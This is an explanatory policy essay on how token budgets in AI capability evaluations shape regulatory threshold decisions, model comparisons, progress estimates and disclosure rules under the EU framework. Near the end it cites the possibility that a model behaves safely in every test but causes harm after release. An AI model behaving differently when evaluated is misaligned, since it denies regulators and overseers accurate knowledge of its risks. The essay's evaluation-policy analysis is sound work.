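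An evaluation can also overstate a model's danger. An evaluator might give the agent 50 million tokens, twenty attempts and feedback on whether each attempt was correct, when real users would have none of these. The model might then score above the legal threshold although it poses little danger in practice. Its developer would pay for unnecessary safeguards, and competitors tested under tighter limits would gain an advantage.

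A regulator can apply a fixed pass mark without comparing two models, but the token budget must also be fixed. If a regulator chose 60% after seeing results with one million tokens and later raised the budget to 50 million, more models would pass although none had changed. Raising the budget may be a good decision, but the regulator should do it openly and reconsider the pass mark at the same time.

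The EU's definition is harder to apply because it depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. To compare them at the same token budget, the evaluator needs to retest the leading models at the new model's budget or re-score them from their logs.

### Is it no more capable than a reference model?

Suppose a developer wants lighter treatment for a new model under the EU Code. The models' true scores on a relevant benchmark are as follows:

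| Tokens per task | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 38% | 48% |
| 10 million | 50% | 60% |

The developer tests the new model with one million tokens and compares the result with a published score for the reference model at ten million. The new model scores 48% and the reference model 50%, so the new one appears slightly less capable. When both models have the same budget, at either one or ten million tokens, the new model is 10 points ahead. If no one challenged the comparison, the developer could skip an external evaluation even though the new model is clearly more capable than the reference model.

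A regulator can prevent this by giving the new model at least as large a token budget as the reference model had. Suppose a new model scores 48% with ten million tokens and the reference model scored 50% with one million. If the tests otherwise match and extra tokens don't lower scores, the new model is no more capable than the reference model at any equal budget in that range. In the earlier example, the regulator would compare the new model's 60% with the reference model's 38%, and the new model would fail.

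The rule can be too strict. If the new model scored 52% with ten million tokens and the reference model 50% with one million, the new model might still be weaker at equal budgets. The developer could settle this by also testing the reference model with ten million tokens. The burden should fall on the developer because it has a reason to run that test.

Even a comparison at equal token budgets can miss a difference that appears at larger budgets, since newer models often gain more from extra tokens. The comparison should therefore include the largest budget relevant to the risk.

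If a rule requires only "no significant difference" between two models' scores, a developer could pass by choosing a small benchmark, because almost any two models will show that result when there are few tasks. The regulator should instead ask for evidence that the new model's lead is smaller than a set margin. For example, if the new model scores 2 points lower and the models get different results on 15% of the tasks, it would take about 360 shared tasks to show with 95% confidence that the new model is no more than 2 points ahead.

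The size of the allowed margin matters more when there are several benchmarks. If a new model and an older one are equally capable and take six independent tests where ties are rare, the new model has only about a 1 in 64 chance of scoring no higher than the older one on all six. Developers will therefore want a generous "negligible margin", but the Code doesn't specify its size.

### How fast is capability rising?

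Article 51 tells the Commission to update its thresholds when technology changes, so estimates of progress can affect the law too. Here the main danger is a change in budgets over time. Suppose last year's best model scored 30% with one million tokens and 35% with ten million, and this year's scores 40% and 55%. The apparent gain depends on which results an analyst compares:

| Last year's budget | This year's budget | Apparent gain |
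|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 10 points |
| 10 million | 10 million | 20 points |
| 1 million | 10 million | 25 points |
| 10 million | 1 million | 5 points |

A company advertising its progress or an official arguing for urgent rules would benefit from the 25-point figure. A company arguing that rules can wait would prefer the 5-point figure. Neither figure measures progress between the models, because each also includes the effect of unequal token budgets.

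Both figures from equal budgets are correct, and they differ because the new model makes better use of extra tokens. A regulator therefore needs the trend measured at several budgets, with older models rerun whenever the budget rises. UK AISI's time-horizon trend was steeper at the larger budget, which shows that testing at a single low budget can understate progress.

A regulator worried about criminals gaining access to hacking tools should follow the trend in scores at constant spending, which also reflects falling prices. A regulator deciding whether a benchmark still separates old models from new ones should compare scores at a constant number of tokens.

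### What developers should disclose

All three decisions require more information than the score. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the Act, the EU already requires developers to document their testing process and evaluation results, so regulators there could add the missing details to that documentation. The table shows a possible list of these details for a hypothetical model that solved 208 of 400 hacking tasks, or 52%.

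| Item | Example | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and units | 10 million tokens per attempt; input, cached input and output at full weight | Whether another model had the same allowance |
| Tokens used per run | Median 3 million; a tenth of runs used under 400,000 | What the runs cost and whether the model used its allowance |
| Runs stopped by the cap | 48 of 400, or 12% | How much a larger cap could add |
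| Slope at the cap | 10 tasks, or 2.5 points, first solved between 5 and 10 million tokens | Whether the score was still rising |
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools and compaction settings | Whether the models had the same software |
| Attempts | One per task | Whether the score counts the best of several tries |
| Feedback | None | Whether the agent learned which answers were wrong |

The developer should state whether the model knew its budget and how the failed runs ended. The regulator should have access to logs showing how many tokens the model had used at each submission, so it can re-score the results at smaller budgets. It could keep the logs confidential, since transcripts of successful attacks would be dangerous to publish.

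### A decision rule for plateaus and rising curves

With this information, a regulator can distinguish a model that is below a threshold from one whose test was too short. UK AISI reports reach and reliability at different budgets to make a similar distinction, and it is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether reach has stopped rising.

Suppose the law sets both a threshold and a required budget. The regulator could then decide as follows:

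| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole margin of error is above the threshold, at the required budget or a smaller one | Above: the duties apply |
| The margin includes the threshold at the required budget | Undecided: test more tasks |
| The whole margin is below the threshold at the required budget, and stopped runs couldn't lift it above | Below |
| The whole margin is below the threshold at the required budget, but a larger budget might lift it above | Below for now, with a date for a new test |
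| The test stopped short of the required budget and stopped runs could lift the score above the threshold | Undecided: continue the stopped runs |

The invented model scored 52%, with a margin of about 5 points. If the threshold is 60% at a required budget of ten million tokens, the model is below it. But 48 runs reached the cap, so a larger budget could in principle raise the score to 64%. The score was also clearly still rising, since the last doubling of the budget added ten successes. Allowing for chance, the true rise was between about 1.2 and 4.6 points. If the score kept rising by 2.5 points per doubling, it would reach 60% at a little over 90 million tokens. The regulator should therefore set a date for a new test.

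If the required budget were 100 million tokens, the regulator couldn't decide yet. The evaluator could continue the 48 stopped runs to the new limit. If 12 or fewer succeeded, the score would be at most 55% and the margin would still end just below 60%. If more than 12 succeeded, the evaluator would need more tasks.

A regulator should be wary of calling a curve flat from a few hundred runs. Even if no run first succeeded in the last doubling of the token budget, an evaluator would need about 1,000 independent runs to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rise of more than 0.3 points, the limit McFadyen and colleagues used. With 400 runs, the true rise could still be as large as 0.75 points. A rise of that size would matter for a model scoring 59.5% but hardly for one scoring 30%, so a regulator should require stronger evidence of flatness when the score is closer to the threshold.

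When the evidence doesn't show whether a model is above a legal capability threshold, the law needs a default. If it treats such models as below the threshold, developers benefit from running short tests. If it presumes that they are above it and lets developers prove otherwise, as the EU does with training compute, developers have a reason to run longer tests.

### The user's budget or the attacker's

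The required budget should depend on who could cause the harm. To compare the quality of coding assistants, a regulator should use the budgets that ordinary customers get. When testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, it should use the budget a serious attacker would use. The EU Code already requires tests to match the relevant misusers, which suggests using the attacker's budget.

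Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, says safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than 100,000 times as much. He wants safety evaluations to project how capability will grow with inference compute. In his ICML talk, he also proposed updating preparedness frameworks, which are developers' policies for handling dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use of large budgets.

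A state could spend the $10 million on many short attempts instead of one long run. Suppose each $100 attempt at some attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An evaluator who makes 300 attempts spends $30,000 and has a 97% chance of seeing no success. A state that makes 100,000 attempts can expect about ten successes. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked. It also leaves out the risk that failed attacks alert the defenders. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have a harder time, since checking each answer might take laboratory work.

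No regulator can spend $10 million per task on a whole benchmark, so Brown's proposal depends on forecasts. Forecasts from cheap runs can differ by 30 points over a single tenfold increase in tokens, and going from $100 to $10 million takes five such increases. A forecast that far out can justify precautions but can't establish a score. Evaluators could improve it by running a few representative tasks at $1,000 and $10,000 and checking whether forecasts from cheaper runs match the results.

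Expensive tests also give early warning of what cheaper systems will do. Brown suggests that capabilities costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. Measured prices have fallen more slowly. Ruiloba Portilla puts the median fall in the cost of achieving a given score on a widely used set of benchmarks at 73-fold per year, though his estimates vary widely with the method. At that rate, the drop from $1 million to $100 would take a little over two years.

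These falls come partly from newer models that need fewer tokens or cost less to run. A test costing $7,300 today may therefore show what some model, though not necessarily the one tested, will do for $100 next year. Such a result is useful for deciding when society needs better defences. It is a weaker reason to restrict a particular model now, unless that model will become much cheaper to run.

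### Objections to longer tests

Developers will probably object first to the cost, but for most decisions this objection is weak. Evaluators only needed to continue the invented model's 48 stopped runs from 10 million to 100 million tokens. UK AISI's most expensive runs cost less than $60 for up to 50 million tokens, and at that rate the extra tokens would cost about $5,000. A company with a frontier model can easily afford that, though independent evaluators would need funding or free access. The objection is much stronger for tests that cost $10,000 per run, since running 400 tasks would cost $4 million. Evaluators should reserve those tests for a few tasks and for models whose results on cheaper tests are close to a threshold.

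Longer tests could also delay a release. Evaluators can run many tasks in parallel, so the delay depends mainly on the longest run, and developers can start testing on nearly finished versions of the model. This works for runs lasting hours or days. Brown raises the harder case of an agent that works for months, and says the only way to know what it will do after a month is to run it for a month. A regulator could let such a model launch with a limit on how long it may run and raise the limit as results come in. A limit like this wouldn't work for a model with open weights, because the developer can't recall the weights after release.

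Another objection to testing with large budgets is that almost nobody will use them. This is right for consumer duties, where the test should use ordinary budgets. The objection is weak for misuse, because one attacker can be enough to cause harm. Ord notes that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks, and so can use far more inference on each. Testing with large budgets also does little harm to developers when it doesn't change scores, as on HealthBench.

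Developers who choose their own cap can do so after seeing the curve. A company seeking lighter treatment could pick the budget at which its model looks weakest beside the reference model, then advertise its model with a score from a larger budget. Regulators can prevent this by fixing the budget, benchmark and scaffold before the tests and requiring developers to submit every run. Outside evaluators can check the results, but NPR describes a power imbalance between them and the companies they assess, and possible conflicts of interest. Their reports will be more credible if the regulator sets the protocol and the company can't withdraw access because of a bad result.

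Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about behaviour outside the settings tested. Longer tests don't solve this problem. A model might still attack a simulated network successfully but fail against a defended one, or behave safely in every test but cause harm after release. A score at a realistic token budget can justify requiring a developer to investigate further or add safeguards, but a low score shouldn't exempt the developer from monitoring its model and reporting incidents.
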